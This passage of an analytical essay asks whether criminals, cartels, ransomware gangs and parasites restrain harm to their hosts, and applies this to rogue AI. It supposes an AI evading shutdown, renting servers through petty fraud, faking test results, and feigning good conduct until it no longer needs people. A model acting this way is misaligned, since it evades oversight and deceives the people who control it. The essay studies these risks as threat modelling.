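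A stake in Sicily's economy doesn't explain this sequence very well. Cosa Nostra depended on Sicilian shops and building contracts about as much in 1991 as in 1993 and 1999. The state's actions did change, first with the convictions, which apparently provoked the violence, and then with its response to that violence. The change of leader may also matter, since Provenzano was more cautious than Riina. One organization's history isn't enough to separate the effect of a new leader from that of new circumstances.

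### Thieves whose victims live elsewhere

Ransomware groups lock up or steal an organization's data and demand payment to undo the damage. Many of them work from Russia or nearby countries and rob companies in North America and Europe, so they live outside the societies they rob. If a stake in a society is what restrains criminals, these groups should show little restraint towards those societies.

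One rule that many Russian-speaking groups do seem to take seriously forbids their partners to attack Russia and most other former Soviet states. The groups live there, and the local police have mostly left them alone as long as they rob foreigners. The rule has little to do with income, since the groups earn nothing in those countries.

Some groups have announced limits on the harm they do to foreigners. In May 2021 an attack by partners of the group DarkSide led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast, to shut it down for several days. As petrol stations ran dry, DarkSide said that it wanted to make money and was not interested in "creating problems for society", and it promised to vet its partners' targets. About a week later it said that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. The promise can be read as concern for the society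 the group lived off, but DarkSide had just attracted the personal attention of the American president, and nobody had time to see whether it would keep its word.

What a successor did is a better test of such promises. The FBI has linked many of the developers and money launderers of ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, to DarkSide. ALPHV's rules put hospitals and other critical infrastructure off limits. In December 2023 the FBI seized part of the group's systems. CPO Magazine reported that ALPHV got some of them back and lifted the restrictions. By February 2024, when the FBI updated its December advisory on the group (FBI 2023), ALPHV had listed nearly 70 more victims, and healthcare was the most common sector among them. The FBI thought the likely reason was a post by the group's administrator encouraging partners to attack hospitals. CISA (2024), the American cybersecurity agency, also described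 healthcare as the partners' main target.

ALPHV spared American hospitals, at least officially, while it had something to lose by attacking them. It stopped sparing them once the police had already struck, though nothing about the hospitals had changed between November and January. In March 2024 it shut down, reportedly keeping a $22 million ransom that it should have shared with the partner who carried out the attack.

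Self-declared limits seem no firmer now. In September 2025 LockBit, a group that police in several countries had raided the year before, told its partners that they could attack power stations until the FBI came to an agreement with it. LockBit was using the limit to bargain, and would presumably restore it if it got the agreement it wanted.

North Korea's thefts are an even harder case, because the thief is a government. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. North Korea trades little with the countries it robs, and it is already under heavy sanctions, so those countries have few further penalties to threaten short of force. It needs buyers for what it steals, which gives it an interest in cryptocurrency keeping some value. But that stake is limited to one market, and North Korea can bankrupt individual companies there without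 making cryptocurrency worthless.

### Cartels that fight and cartels that hide

The political scientist Benjamin Lessing explains restraint without relying on criminals' stake in their host society's prosperity. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, Lessing (2014) asked why some drug cartels fight the state. Rebels fight governments because they hope to replace them or break away. Cartels want neither, and fighting the state brings more police down on them, so most traffickers in most countries avoid it.

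Lessing's answer is based on how crackdowns affect bribes. Suppose a government orders a crackdown in a country where many police officers take bribes. Each officer can now do more damage to a cartel, and so can ask for a bigger bribe to leave it alone. A cartel can push bribes back down by threatening to kill officers who ask too much. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much additional enforcement the violence attracts. If the government is already going after every cartel as hard as it can, violence attracts no more. If the government saves its harshest treatment for cartels that shoot at the police, a cartel does better to pay the bribe and avoid violence. Lessing calls this second policy *conditional repression*. It applies the old principle of marginal deterrence, that worse crimes should bring worse penalties, to whole organizations.

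He compared two crackdowns that started within about two years of each other. In December 2006 Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón, sent in the army and promised to pursue all cartels without distinction. By the end of his term Mexico had seen some 60,000 killings, and violence between cartels and the state had risen ninefold. Rio de Janeiro changed its approach in 2008, after decades of militarized policing. Its police had killed 1,330 civilians in 2007. According to InSight Crime, a news site that covers organized crime in Latin America, officials announced in advance which poor neighbourhoods the police would occupy, so that traffickers could leave or disarm. The police then put preventing violence ahead of stopping drug sales. By 2012 violence between the traffickers and the state had fallen by 68%.

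Traffickers in Rio needed the city's customers just as much in 2007 as in 2012, so their stake can't explain the change. Later events also fit Lessing's account. The programme's success led to demands for it in more neighbourhoods, the police spread themselves too thinly, and the violence returned.

Colombia in the 1980s offers a different sort of comparison. The Medellín and Cali cartels sold the same drug from the same country. Medellín's leader, Pablo Escobar, bombed and assassinated his way to a ban on extradition, promising to stop as soon as he got it, while Cali deliberately avoided violence. If dependence on Colombia had settled the matter, the two should have behaved alike. (The comparison is also awkward for Lessing, since both faced the same government. His theory explains why fighting was attractive in Colombia better than it explains why only one of them chose it.)

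His evidence comes from only a handful of cases in which much else was going on, and it concerns violence against the state, which is only part of the harm. About 88% of Mexico's drug-related killings were cartels killing each other, and the traffickers whom Rio persuaded to stop shooting at the police went on selling drugs.

### How to tell fear from a stake

Fear of a crackdown also works best on groups that expect to be around next year, because conditional repression threatens them with the loss of a business they hope to keep running. ALPHV had a business to protect until the FBI disrupted it. Fear and a stake therefore both require a criminal who cares about the future. But a criminal with a stake would spare his victims even if there were no police, while one who is just afraid would spare them only as long as someone could hurt him.

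The FDLR's conduct before Kimia II is close to a case of restraint without police. Before 2009 nobody could punish the group in the villages it ruled, and it mostly left them alone. Afterwards, soldiers in the district made raiding riskier, yet raids increased more than fourfold. Fear of the army did lead the rebels to avoid villages where soldiers were present, but it can't explain why they behaved better when they had nobody to fear.

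In Rio, and probably in Sicily after 1993, the groups' dependence on their surroundings stayed much the same while the threat from the state changed, and their violence changed with that threat. So the evidence that a stake restrains criminal groups is good where an armed group is the only government a village has, and weak where there is a real government to fear, which is where most organized crime is found.

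The type of damage a gang avoids can also show why it holds back. A gang that holds back out of fear worries about harm that people notice and trace to it, such as a murdered judge. A gang with a large stake should also avoid harm that nobody would blame on it, because it would still lose income. The lost investment in Apulia and Basilicata was harm of this second kind. It built up over decades, no single crime caused it, and the police could not have arrested anyone for it. The mafias there did not avoid it, which suggests that their stake was too small to matter much at that scale.

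The most useful cases would be crackdowns that fall on a group however it behaves, because the two explanations then predict different victims. A cartel under such pressure attacks officials to bring down the price of bribes, on Lessing's account, or loses the prospect of future income and robs the people it used to tax, on Olson's. The FDLR avoided the soldiers and robbed the villagers, which fits Olson's account. Mexico's cartels attacked the state after 2006. Finding out whether they also lost interest in their neighbours' survival would require village-by-village records of what shops and farms in their territory paid them before and after the crackdown, like the records from Basile.

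## Other reasons to hold back: punishment, social ties and shared survival

Traffickers in Rio, and probably the Sicilian mafia, held back mainly because of what the state might do to them. So a criminal with hardly any stake in the host society can still have good reasons to limit the harm he does. Besides fearing punishment, he may have a job and a family to lose, and he has a body that needs food and clean air. People might be able to live alongside an AI system without a stake if one of these restraints worked on it.

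### Punishment that leaves nothing to add

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, explained why it is a mistake to impose the maximum penalty for every crime. If offenders respond to the size of a penalty, as Becker assumed, harsher sentences can deter crime without extra police. But someone who has decided to break the law still has to decide how serious a crime to commit, and the penalty affects that decision only if it is heavier for the worse crime. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Stigler called the extra discouragement attached to the worse crime *marginal deterrence*.

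Suppose one witness has seen a robber's face. If he spares her, he has a 60% chance of going to prison, and if he kills her, the chance falls to 30%. Robbery carries a sentence of 10 years and murder 30. On average, he would spend 6 years in prison if he spares her and 9 if he kills her, so he spares her. If the legislature raises the sentence for robbery to 30 years as well, the average rises to 18 years if he spares her but stays at 9 if he kills her. The tougher law may prevent some robberies, but it gives this robber a reason to kill the witness.

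A man already wanted for a crime that carries 30 years is in the same position under the old law, since he will get 30 years if caught, whatever he does to the witness. A gang is also in that position if it expects the government to go after it with full force however it behaves, as Mexico's cartels had reason to expect after 2006.

A criminal's calculation also depends on the chance of punishment. Stigler noted that the state pursues people who commit larger crimes more tenaciously, so that chance can keep rising after the punishment itself has reached its limit. If killing the witness brought in enough detectives to raise the robber's risk of prison to 70%, killing her would mean an expected 21 years in prison, compared with 18 for sparing her, and he would be better off sparing her even under the tougher law.

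Developers shut down, delete or retrain AI systems for faults far smaller than a catastrophe. A rogue AI may therefore face its maximum penalty just for being found, and if it expects to be shut down whatever it does, it has no heavier penalty to fear. It might still care how hard people look for it. A system that used petty fraud to rent servers could go unnoticed for years, whereas several governments would search for one that blacked out a city. This gives it a reason to limit itself to small crimes, but only if it wants to keep running and thinks a determined search would probably succeed.

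### A job to lose

An arrest that barely affects one person can ruin another. In 1957 the sociologist Jackson Toby used this difference to explain why only some boys from rough neighbourhoods became hoodlums. He assumed that all of them felt tempted. A boy who did well at school risked a promising career if he was caught stealing, while a boy who was failing had much less to lose. Toby called what the successful boy could lose a *stake in conformity*.

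A stake in conformity differs from a stake in the host society. A security guard who is arrested loses his job even if the economy is doing fine. Like fear of punishment, a stake in conformity therefore gives no protection against harm that nobody would notice or trace to the offender.

Travis Hirschi's *Causes of Delinquency* (1969) made ties of this sort into a general theory. Criminologists had usually tried to explain why some people offend, but Hirschi wanted to know why most people don't. He argued that a bond with society holds them back. They are attached to parents, teachers and friends whose opinion matters to them, have committed years to an education or a career, are busy with ordinary activities, and believe that the rules deserve to be obeyed. *Controlling Male Aggression in Intimate Relationships* observes that legal punishment plays no explicit part in this theory, although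 respect for the law does. Attachment and belief can also restrain people who don't expect to be caught. For example, a boy about to steal might stop because he thinks of his mother's face.

The best-known experimental evidence on the stake in conformity comes from domestic violence. In 1984, a randomized trial in Minneapolis reported that arresting a violent partner roughly halved repeat offences, and the American government paid for further trials in other cities. *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, 1992) studied 1,200 cases of minor domestic assault in Milwaukee from 1987 and 1988. Officers at the scene telephoned the researchers, who opened a sealed envelope and read out one of three instructions: an ordinary arrest with about 11 hours in custody, a short arrest with about three hours, or a warning with no arrest. Officers followed the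 instruction in 98% of cases. Prosecutors charged fewer than 5% of those arrested, so for most of them the arrest was the only punishment.

Police across the city reported every domestic assault they encountered to a women's shelter, and Sherman and colleagues counted those reports for up to 22 months. Arrest had no lasting deterrent effect over the whole sample, but it had opposite effects on suspects with jobs and those without.

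| New reports per 100 suspects per year | Warning | Ordinary arrest | Short arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 60 | 50 | 48 |
| Unemployed | 52 | 75 | 84 |

Arrest was associated with 16 to 19% fewer reports than a warning among employed suspects, and 44 to 61% more among unemployed suspects. Most of the jobs were modest, such as car wash attendant or grocery cashier, so if employment made the difference, it did not have to be a career in Toby's sense. Hirschi's theory implies that marriage should matter just as much, but its effect could easily have been due to chance.

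This result needs caution because the envelopes assigned arrests at random but not jobs, and people with jobs differ from people without them in many other ways. Sherman had predicted years earlier that people on the margins of society would be harder to deter, which counts in favour of the result, but the trial did not randomize arrests separately for people with and without jobs. Sherman and colleagues themselves warned that a comparison of this kind cannot prove cause. They also overstated the difference, writing that having a job cut the arrested group's rate by 58%. They apparently read a regression coefficient of −0.585 as a percentage, but the coefficient is on a logarithmic scale, and the correct figure is about 44%.

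Trials in other cities gave some support. According to Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Individuals*, an online summary of a trial with 907 cases in Dade County, Florida, arrest deterred employed suspects and increased assaults by unemployed ones. Marriage again made no significant difference. Berk, Campbell and colleagues (1992), in *Deterrent Effect of Arrest*, combined data from four of the cities and also found that arrest worked better on some suspects than on others. They doubted that officers at the scene could tell which suspects those were.

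Garner, Fagan and Maxwell (1995), in *Published Findings from the Spouse Assault Replication Program*, objected that the employment finding rested on a small part of the data, was less consistent than Sherman's group had suggested, and applied Toby's idea after the results were in. They also counted 162 reasonable ways to compare just the share of suspects who reoffended in the trials. Researchers who can choose among that many comparisons will find some striking differences by luck.

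The same three researchers, Maxwell, Garner and Fagan (2002), later pooled 4,032 cases from five cities in *The Preventive Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence*. All the suspects were men who had assaulted a female partner. Victims reported about 30% fewer new incidents after an arrest. Police records showed a drop of only 8%, which could have been chance, and there was no sign that arrest increased violence in the long run. The effect was about the same in every city. This casts some doubt on the Milwaukee finding, because 55% of Milwaukee's suspects were out of work, compared with 28% of the pooled sample. If arrest made unemployed men more violent, it should have worked noticeably less well there. Sherman and Harris (2014), in *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects*, cite the pooled study as confirming the difference between employed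 and jobless suspects. But the pooled study used employment only as a control and reports no test of whether arrest worked differently for the two groups. It is plausible that people with a job to lose are easier to deter, and the idea has some experimental support, but these trials don't settle it.

Social ties can also encourage crime. A man whose brothers, friends and employer all belong to the Camorra will lose their respect if he refuses to commit crimes.

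An AI agent could have something like a job to lose. If it worked for years under one name and built up a record that customers relied on, it would lose that record if it were exposed for fraud. But a rogue AI could probably take a new name more easily than a security guard can, so this restraint depends on whether its customers check who they are dealing with. Attachment and belief are closer to what developers are trying to produce when they train a system to care about people and follow rules. In a misaligned AI, that training has by definition at least partly failed. The AI may still have some scruples, since a coding assistant that fakes its test results might refuse to help someone hurt a child. But nobody can assume a system has scruples just because it talks as though it does.

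### Needing the same air

Many criminals have no job, no close family and no fear of the police, but they still need air to breathe. A restraint from *shared survival* is a reason not to destroy something that everyone, including the offender, needs to stay alive. It applies even to people with no stake in the economy. A hermit who grows his own food would lose nothing if the banks failed, but he would die with everyone else if all crops failed.

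A ransomware group based in Russia has almost no stake in whether a hospital in Ohio stays open. But a deadly epidemic that started in Ohio could reach Moscow within days, and the group's members and their parents would be as likely to catch it as anyone else. North Korea's government couldn't count on keeping such a disease out either.

Nuclear weapons show how this restraint differs from punishment. A country that launches a nuclear attack has to fear retaliation, which is punishment. In 1983 a group of scientists that included Carl Sagan argued that smoke from burning cities could also darken and cool much of the planet. If they were right, a country that struck first could lose its harvests even if nobody struck back, so its leaders would have a reason not to attack even an enemy that couldn't retaliate.

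Shared survival restrains people only from harm that would come back to them. It does nothing to stop a murder, a fraud or a famine on another continent. Like a small stake, it is also weak against damage that many people cause a little at a time. It also depends on people knowing what would kill them, because someone who wrongly believes that a disaster will pass him by won't be restrained by it.

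### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any criminal gang to wanting the end of the world. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, began as a yoga teacher in the 1980s and taught that only the spiritually advanced would survive a coming catastrophic war. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. The movement then spent a great deal of money and used many science graduates to work on weapons of mass destruction. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more abroad, particularly in Russia.

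The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed former Aum members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999) and concluded that Asahara had gone from predicting Armageddon to wanting to bring it about. Aum also taught that killing could be a kindness because it saved the victim from accumulating more bad karma. A believer could therefore plan mass murder without thinking of it as harm.

The group's two worst attacks had more ordinary motives. In June 1994 members released nerve gas in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. Eight people eventually died. In March 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. They apparently hoped to disrupt police raids they knew were coming, but the police raided anyway two days later. Japan hanged Asahara and 12 followers in 2018.

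Aum's members wanted to live, and for the most part they seem to have had the restraint of shared survival, but they reasoned their way around it through a false belief about who would survive. The five men who released the gas on the trains got off and drove away with accomplices who were waiting for them. Asahara expected some of humanity to survive the war, including his own followers.

Earlier in the 1990s Aum had also tried several times to cause mass death through disease, but as far as anyone knows it harmed nobody. The group's incompetence protected Tokyo then. Aum is therefore weak evidence about how well shared survival restrains people, but it does show that shared survival can fail to restrain a wealthy organization with trained scientists.

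### People who would accept the end of humanity

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, has tried to work out who would press a button that killed everyone. Torres's classification, set out in several articles from 2016 onwards, includes four kinds of people.

Apocalyptic believers, such as Aum's leaders, think that destruction will lead to something better, in this world or the next. Some radical environmentalists think the rest of nature would be better off without us, and in the 1990s a tiny group called the Gaia Liberation Front advocated human extinction. A third group reaches the same conclusion through moral theory. If reducing suffering were all that mattered, killing everyone painlessly would be a duty, as the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 in objecting to that view. The last group, which Torres calls idiosyncratic actors, has private reasons,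 often rage. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting, wrote in his journal that he wanted to wipe out humankind.

All the people in this classification have bodies that need the same things as everyone else's. Harris killed himself at the end of the attack, so he evidently no longer cared about his own survival. The environmentalist and the moral theorist may want to live but care more about something else. Overriding the restraint of shared survival takes an unusual belief or state of mind, which is presumably why so few people do it.

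It is hard to estimate how few people would press the button, and even a small share may be too many. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. These people have done limited harm because nobody has had such a button. Nick Bostrom's idea of a "vulnerable world" concerns what would happen if technology supplied one.

The rarity of such people also doesn't prove that shared survival restrains everybody else. Most people wouldn't want to kill eight billion others even if they were certain to survive. But some criminals have very little sympathy for strangers, and the prospect of dying too may matter a good deal to them.

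### A restraint that comes with having a body

A stake in society, fear of punishment and social ties each restrain only some offenders. Shared survival matters to any offender who wants to stay alive, or wants someone he loves to. A man who wants to rob banks, win a drug war or rule a country still needs food and a habitable world. Shared survival therefore applies to the offenders whom the other restraints miss, including the raiders in eastern Congo after they lost their tax income and hackers protected by a friendly government.

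An AI system doesn't have this restraint by nature. It needs electricity, working computers and some way of replacing them when they fail, so a war that wrecked power stations would threaten it as well as us. An epidemic would not threaten it directly, because its servers would keep running until something broke that needed a human to repair it. As long as it depends on people's work, an AI trying to keep running has a reason to keep some of them alive. But machines might one day do that work, whereas humans have no substitute for air.

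People who plan a catastrophe also need helpers, and nearly all the helpers they could recruit want to live. Aum depended on dozens of skilled members, any of whom could have left or gone to the police. A rogue AI that could copy itself would not have to persuade anyone, and its copies would probably share its goal.

None of this gives an AI a motive to harm anybody. Most rogue AIs might be as uninterested in causing an epidemic as most burglars are, and a system committing petty fraud would behave the same whether or not a disease could kill it. The missing restraint would matter if a system found that a plan worked better with people out of the way, or if it was indifferent to a side effect that would kill them. A human engineer who thought of the virus in Bengio's climate example would see at once that they would die too.

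## Parasites that spare their hosts and parasites that kill them

When Schelling wrote in 1967 that an extortionist, like a parasite, wants a healthy host, many biologists believed that parasites evolve to be mild. A parasite that kills its host loses its home and its food, they reasoned, so deadly strains should die out and every parasite should eventually become harmless. The pathologist Theobald Smith was among the first to develop this idea, though his own theory was more complicated than the version that became famous, according to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*. Biologists were so sure of the idea that they used it to judge how long a parasite had been infecting its host. "If you found a virulent association, you assumed it was recent," the evolutionary biologist Bruce Levin told Science (2003).

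Biologists began to abandon the belief in the 1980s. They still accept that a dead host is usually a loss to the parasite, but a parasite can also gain from the very processes that harm its host. (Parasites have no intentions, so "restraint" in a parasite only means that the less harmful strains spread more.)

### How much harm pays

*Virulence* is the harm a parasite does to its host, and most models measure it as an added risk of death. In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May argued that virulence is a disadvantage that comes with spreading. A virus that multiplies faster makes its host sicker, but it also puts more virus into each cough or mosquito bite. *Virulence evolution and the trade-off hypothesis* (Alizon, Hurford and colleagues, 2009) reviews more than two decades of work on this idea.

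Let *m* be the rate at which hosts die of other causes, *a* the extra death rate that the infection adds, and *b*(*a*) the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a year while all the others are uninfected. If hosts never recover, an infected one lives for 1 / (*m* + *a*) years on average. The total number of infections it causes, which epidemiologists write as *R*₀, is therefore

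*R*₀ = *b*(*a*) / (*m* + *a*)

If *b* were the same for every strain, this total would be largest at *a* = 0, and the old belief would be right. Suppose instead that *b* = *c*√*a* for some constant *c*, so a strain must be four times as virulent to spread twice as fast. The slope of *R*₀ is then *c*(*m* − *a*) / (2√*a*(*m* + *a*)²), which is positive while *a* is below *m* and negative above it, so the most successful strain has *a* = *m*. That strain doubles its host's death rate and so halves the host's expected remaining life.

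For example, take hosts that live ten years on average when healthy, so that *m* is 0.1, and let *c* be 1.265.

| Strain | Added death rate per year (*a*) | New infections per year (*b*) | Years an infected host lives | Total new infections (*R*₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.025 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Middling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

The severe strain does worse than the middling one because it kills its hosts too soon, so a parasite's dependence on its hosts does limit the harm it does here. But the middling strain still halves its hosts' remaining lives, much as Olson's settled bandit takes half the harvest.

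In the formula, a parasite whose host is likely to die soon corresponds to the taker in a hurry. If predators kill hosts more often, *m* rises and so does the best virulence for the parasite, because it loses less by killing an animal that would soon have died anyway. Experiments on this have had mixed results, according to *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015). In several, parasites became deadlier when researchers forced them to spread early from short-lived hosts, but in another, the parasite became milder when researchers kept replacing 80% of the hosts.

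Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, stressed that the result holds only if the rate of spread rises more and more slowly as virulence rises, as a square root does. If doubling the virulence always doubled the rate of spread, *R*₀ would keep rising with virulence and nothing in the model would favor restraint. They complained that researchers had rarely checked the shape of this curve.

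The total number of infections a host causes over its lifetime also matters only once uninfected hosts have become scarce. At the start of an epidemic, the strain that spreads fastest wins. Infections with the severe strain grow by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 a year for each existing infection, and those with the middling strain by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. When the middling strain has spread until only half the hosts are uninfected, each strain causes new infections at half its former rate, so the middling strain holds steady while the severe one shrinks by 0.1 a year. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment with a virus of bacteria in which the more harmful strain dominated early in the epidemic and the milder one took over later, as a mathematical model had predicted. A gang with plenty of untouched towns within reach would likewise have little reason to spare any of them.

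### Rabbits and myxoma

The best-known evidence comes from an attempt to get rid of Australia's rabbits. Myxoma virus causes a harmless lump on the skin of a South American forest rabbit, but it kills European rabbits, which settlers had brought to Australia. In 1950 scientists released a strain that killed 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected, usually within 10 to 12 days. That summer it spread across the south-east of the country and killed at least tens of millions.

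Milder strains soon replaced it. Between 1951 and 1980, most field strains killed 60 to 95% of laboratory rabbits in 17 to 28 days (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022, *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*). Rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus, but the mildest strains spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems controlled them too quickly. So the virus became less deadly, as the old belief predicted, but stopped at a level that still killed most infected rabbits.

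The rabbits evolved too. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that at one site in New South Wales, the share that died from a standard strain fell from 90% to 26% over seven yearly outbreaks. The virus seems to have evolved in response, and after sixty years of living with the rabbits it had not become harmless. When researchers infected susceptible laboratory rabbits with five strains collected around 2012, three of the strains killed every rabbit. These newer strains kill in a different way, by letting bacteria overrun the body, so their death rates aren't strictly comparable with those of the 1950s.

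Ebert and Bull doubted that this history is much of a guide to parasites in general. The scientists had picked an unnaturally lethal strain and released it on a species that was not its usual host, so almost any change would have made it milder. It is less clear that selection could fine-tune virulence within the normal range.

### HIV

HIV is a better test of fine-tuning. In an untreated person, the amount of virus in the blood settles at a fairly steady level for years, but that level varies more than 10,000-fold between people. People with more virus are more infectious and develop AIDS sooner. In 2007 Christophe Fraser and colleagues used data from 123 Dutch gay men to estimate how long the infection lasted, and data from heterosexuals in Zambia and Uganda to estimate how infectious people were. HealthDay's *HIV Transmission Highest for Intermediate Viral Loads* reported that intermediate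 levels gave the virus the most chances to spread and were also the most common. *An HIV Epidemic Model Based on Viral Load Dynamics* puts the level predicted to be best for spread at about 33,000 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood, and the median across 57 studies at about 28,000.

That is a close match, but later work complicated it. Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues (2016), in *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda*, followed 817 couples in which one partner had HIV and the other did not at first. The chance of transmission rose from about 2% a year at the lowest levels of virus to 14% at the highest, while the expected time to AIDS, estimated from other people in the same district, fell from 40 years to 5. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.7 infections at either extreme and more at levels in between. The level that produced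 the most infections was about 2,500 copies, a thirteenth of the earlier estimate. Levels in new infections fell as the model predicted, from a typical 30,000 copies in the late 1990s to about 9,000 after 2010, although the last figure comes from 27 people.

In Europe and North America, however, the level of virus has been rising. The theory fits both trends if the virus started above its best level in Uganda and below it elsewhere. Because the theory can fit a rise and a fall equally well, testing it requires an independent estimate of the best level in each place, and the estimates so far differ widely.

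Ebert and Bull had raised a more basic objection before any of this work. HIV kills about ten years after infection, and there was indirect evidence that most transmission happened in the first months. If so, the host's death would barely reduce the virus's spread. But in the simulations in *An HIV Epidemic Model*, only about a fifth of transmissions came from people in their first year of infection. On balance, HIV is probably the best example in humans of a parasite whose harm is limited by its need for a living host, though it still kills nearly everyone who goes untreated.

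### Parasites that stay where they are

The strongest experimental support comes from parasites that pass from parent to offspring. A parasite that spreads this way needs its host to survive and breed, so its interests are close to the host's. Cressler and colleagues found strong support for the prediction in experiments. Parasites became milder when researchers made them rely more on passing from parent to offspring, and more harmful when they had more chances to infect unrelated hosts. Almost all parasites that pass from parent to offspring can also infect unrelated hosts, so completely shared interests are rare in nature.

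How far a parasite can spread also affects how harmful it becomes. In experiments with bacteria and the viruses that infect them, milder viruses evolved when researchers let them spread only to nearby bacteria. A harmful strain that can't travel uses up the uninfected hosts around it. This is the closest parallel in biology to Olson's contrast between settled and roving bandits, and the result fits his argument.

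### Rivals in the same host

Strains that share a host are in the same position as the four takers in the village. If one strain grows slowly, the others use what it leaves. In mice infected with several strains of malaria, the most virulent strain came to dominate. Water fleas infected with several strains of a bacterium suffered about as much harm as the most virulent strain would have caused alone. In models, strains show more restraint when they are close relatives, because most of what one spares goes to its kin.

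Rivals can also arise inside a single infection. HIV mutates quickly, and over the years the faster-growing mutants in one person should crowd out the slower ones, even if the person then dies sooner and infects fewer others. Biologists call this *short-sighted evolution*. Yet levels of HIV change only modestly during the long middle stage of infection. Longley, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations*, suggest that the level depends on many mutations that each slow the virus very slightly. In their model, selection removes these mutations so gradually that the virus has little time to become deadlier before it passes to someone else. So HIV may stay less deadly than it could be only because competition inside the host works too slowly.

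### Hosts caught by accident

The trade-off formula assumes that the parasite spreads from the host it harms. If it doesn't, *b* is zero in that host, and the host's survival makes no difference to selection on the parasite. The fox tapeworm breeds in foxes, which catch it by eating infected voles. People who swallow its eggs can develop growths in the liver that are usually fatal without treatment, but foxes don't eat people, so a tapeworm in a person almost never spreads, whether or not the person dies.

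The same thing can happen within one body. The polio virus lives in the gut, usually without causing obvious harm, but in a few people it reaches the nervous system and can paralyse them. Paralysis doesn't help the virus spread, and it is too rare for natural selection to have much effect on it. Levin (1996), in *The evolution and maintenance of virulence in microparasites*, lists this kind of coincidental harm among the main explanations for why microbes make us ill.

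A parasite may also have other hosts to fall back on, which in bargaining terms are its outside option. A fungus that infects amphibian skin has helped drive dozens of frog species to extinction in recent decades. It lives on hundreds of species, some of which tolerate it, so losing any one of them affects it little.

Some worries about AI fit coincidental harm better than predation. In Bengio's hypothetical, an AI asked to fix climate change kills people because they are in the way, and it gains nothing else from them. Ransomware groups are an intermediate case because they need their victims' money but not the hospitals they attack, and they live somewhere else.

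### Surviving without a host

In 1923 Lord Carnarvon died a few months after entering the tomb of Tutankhamun, and people blamed a curse. Biologists borrowed the story for the idea that parasites able to wait for years outside a body can afford to be deadly. To see how this would work, suppose that a host's remains stay infectious for *w* years after it dies. Then

*R*₀ = *b*(*a*) × [1 / (*m* + *a*) + *w*]

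Killing the host sooner reduces only the first term in the brackets. With *w* = 0, the middling strain in the table causes 2.0 infections and the severe one causes 1.6. If remains stay infectious for one year, both strains cause 2.4. At two years, the severe strain causes 3.2 and the middling one 2.8. The longer the parasite lasts outside the host, the less the host's survival matters to its spread. If it lasts long enough, the strain with the highest *b* spreads most, however quickly it kills. Anthrax is an extreme case, since the bacteria spread mainly from the carcasses of animals they have killed and their spores can survive in soil for decades.

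But suppose instead that hosts shed spores only while they are alive. If spores then last twice as long, both totals double, to 4.0 and 3.2, and the middling strain still wins. In a 1996 model by Sebastian Bonhoeffer, Richard Lenski and Dieter Ebert, longer survival outside the host favoured deadlier strains only while an infection was still spreading, and made no difference once it had become endemic. In later models, longer survival does favour deadlier strains if the parasites spread after the host's death or compete with other strains in the same host.

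Walther and Ewald's *Pathogen survival in the external environment and the evolution of virulence* compared 16 microbes that infect the human airways. Those that lasted longer outside the body tended to kill a larger share of the people they infected, with smallpox and tuberculosis at the durable, deadly end and the common cold at the other. But this is a correlation among very different organisms, and 16 viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli* showed the opposite pattern, with the more virulent ones surviving less well outside. *Variation in bacterial pathotype is consistent with the sit-and-wait hypothesis* points out that a microbe may have to use resources for toughness that it could otherwise use for growth, though its own results favour Walther and Ewald. As of their 2015 review, Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that had changed how much a parasite relied on spreading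 through the environment and measured the effect on its virulence.

### Selection can't look ahead

A host in these models is one animal among many, and its parasites can move on to others, so it is more like a single shop or village that criminals prey on than a national economy. Nothing in the trade-off model protects the host species as a whole, because a strain that spares hosts gains nothing if other strains use them up. *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution* (Rafaluk, Gildenhard and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which flour beetles and a microscopic parasite evolved together. The parasite quickly became more virulent, and the beetles died out.

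Selection could act on AI systems too, if they copied themselves and the copies differed. Those that copied fastest would become the most common, even if none had planned it. Copies of the same system might behave like closely related strains and leave resources for one another, while systems from rival developers would have less reason to.

But criminals can plan, and so can capable AI systems. A gang leader who sees shops closing can lower his demands before his income collapses, whereas a virus becomes milder only after its deadlier strains have killed their hosts and spread less. Foresight can therefore produce restraint where selection would not. It also lets a criminal or an AI system behave well on purpose until it no longer needs its host, which a virus cannot do. An AI system that expected to become self-sufficient might do this, and then years of harmless conduct would be poor evidence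 of how it would act once it could manage without people.

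## How far AI systems depend on people, and for how long

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines would one day replace humans as the dominant kind of life on Earth. He thought they would probably treat us kindly, because they would still need people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. Their existence, he wrote, would be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals".

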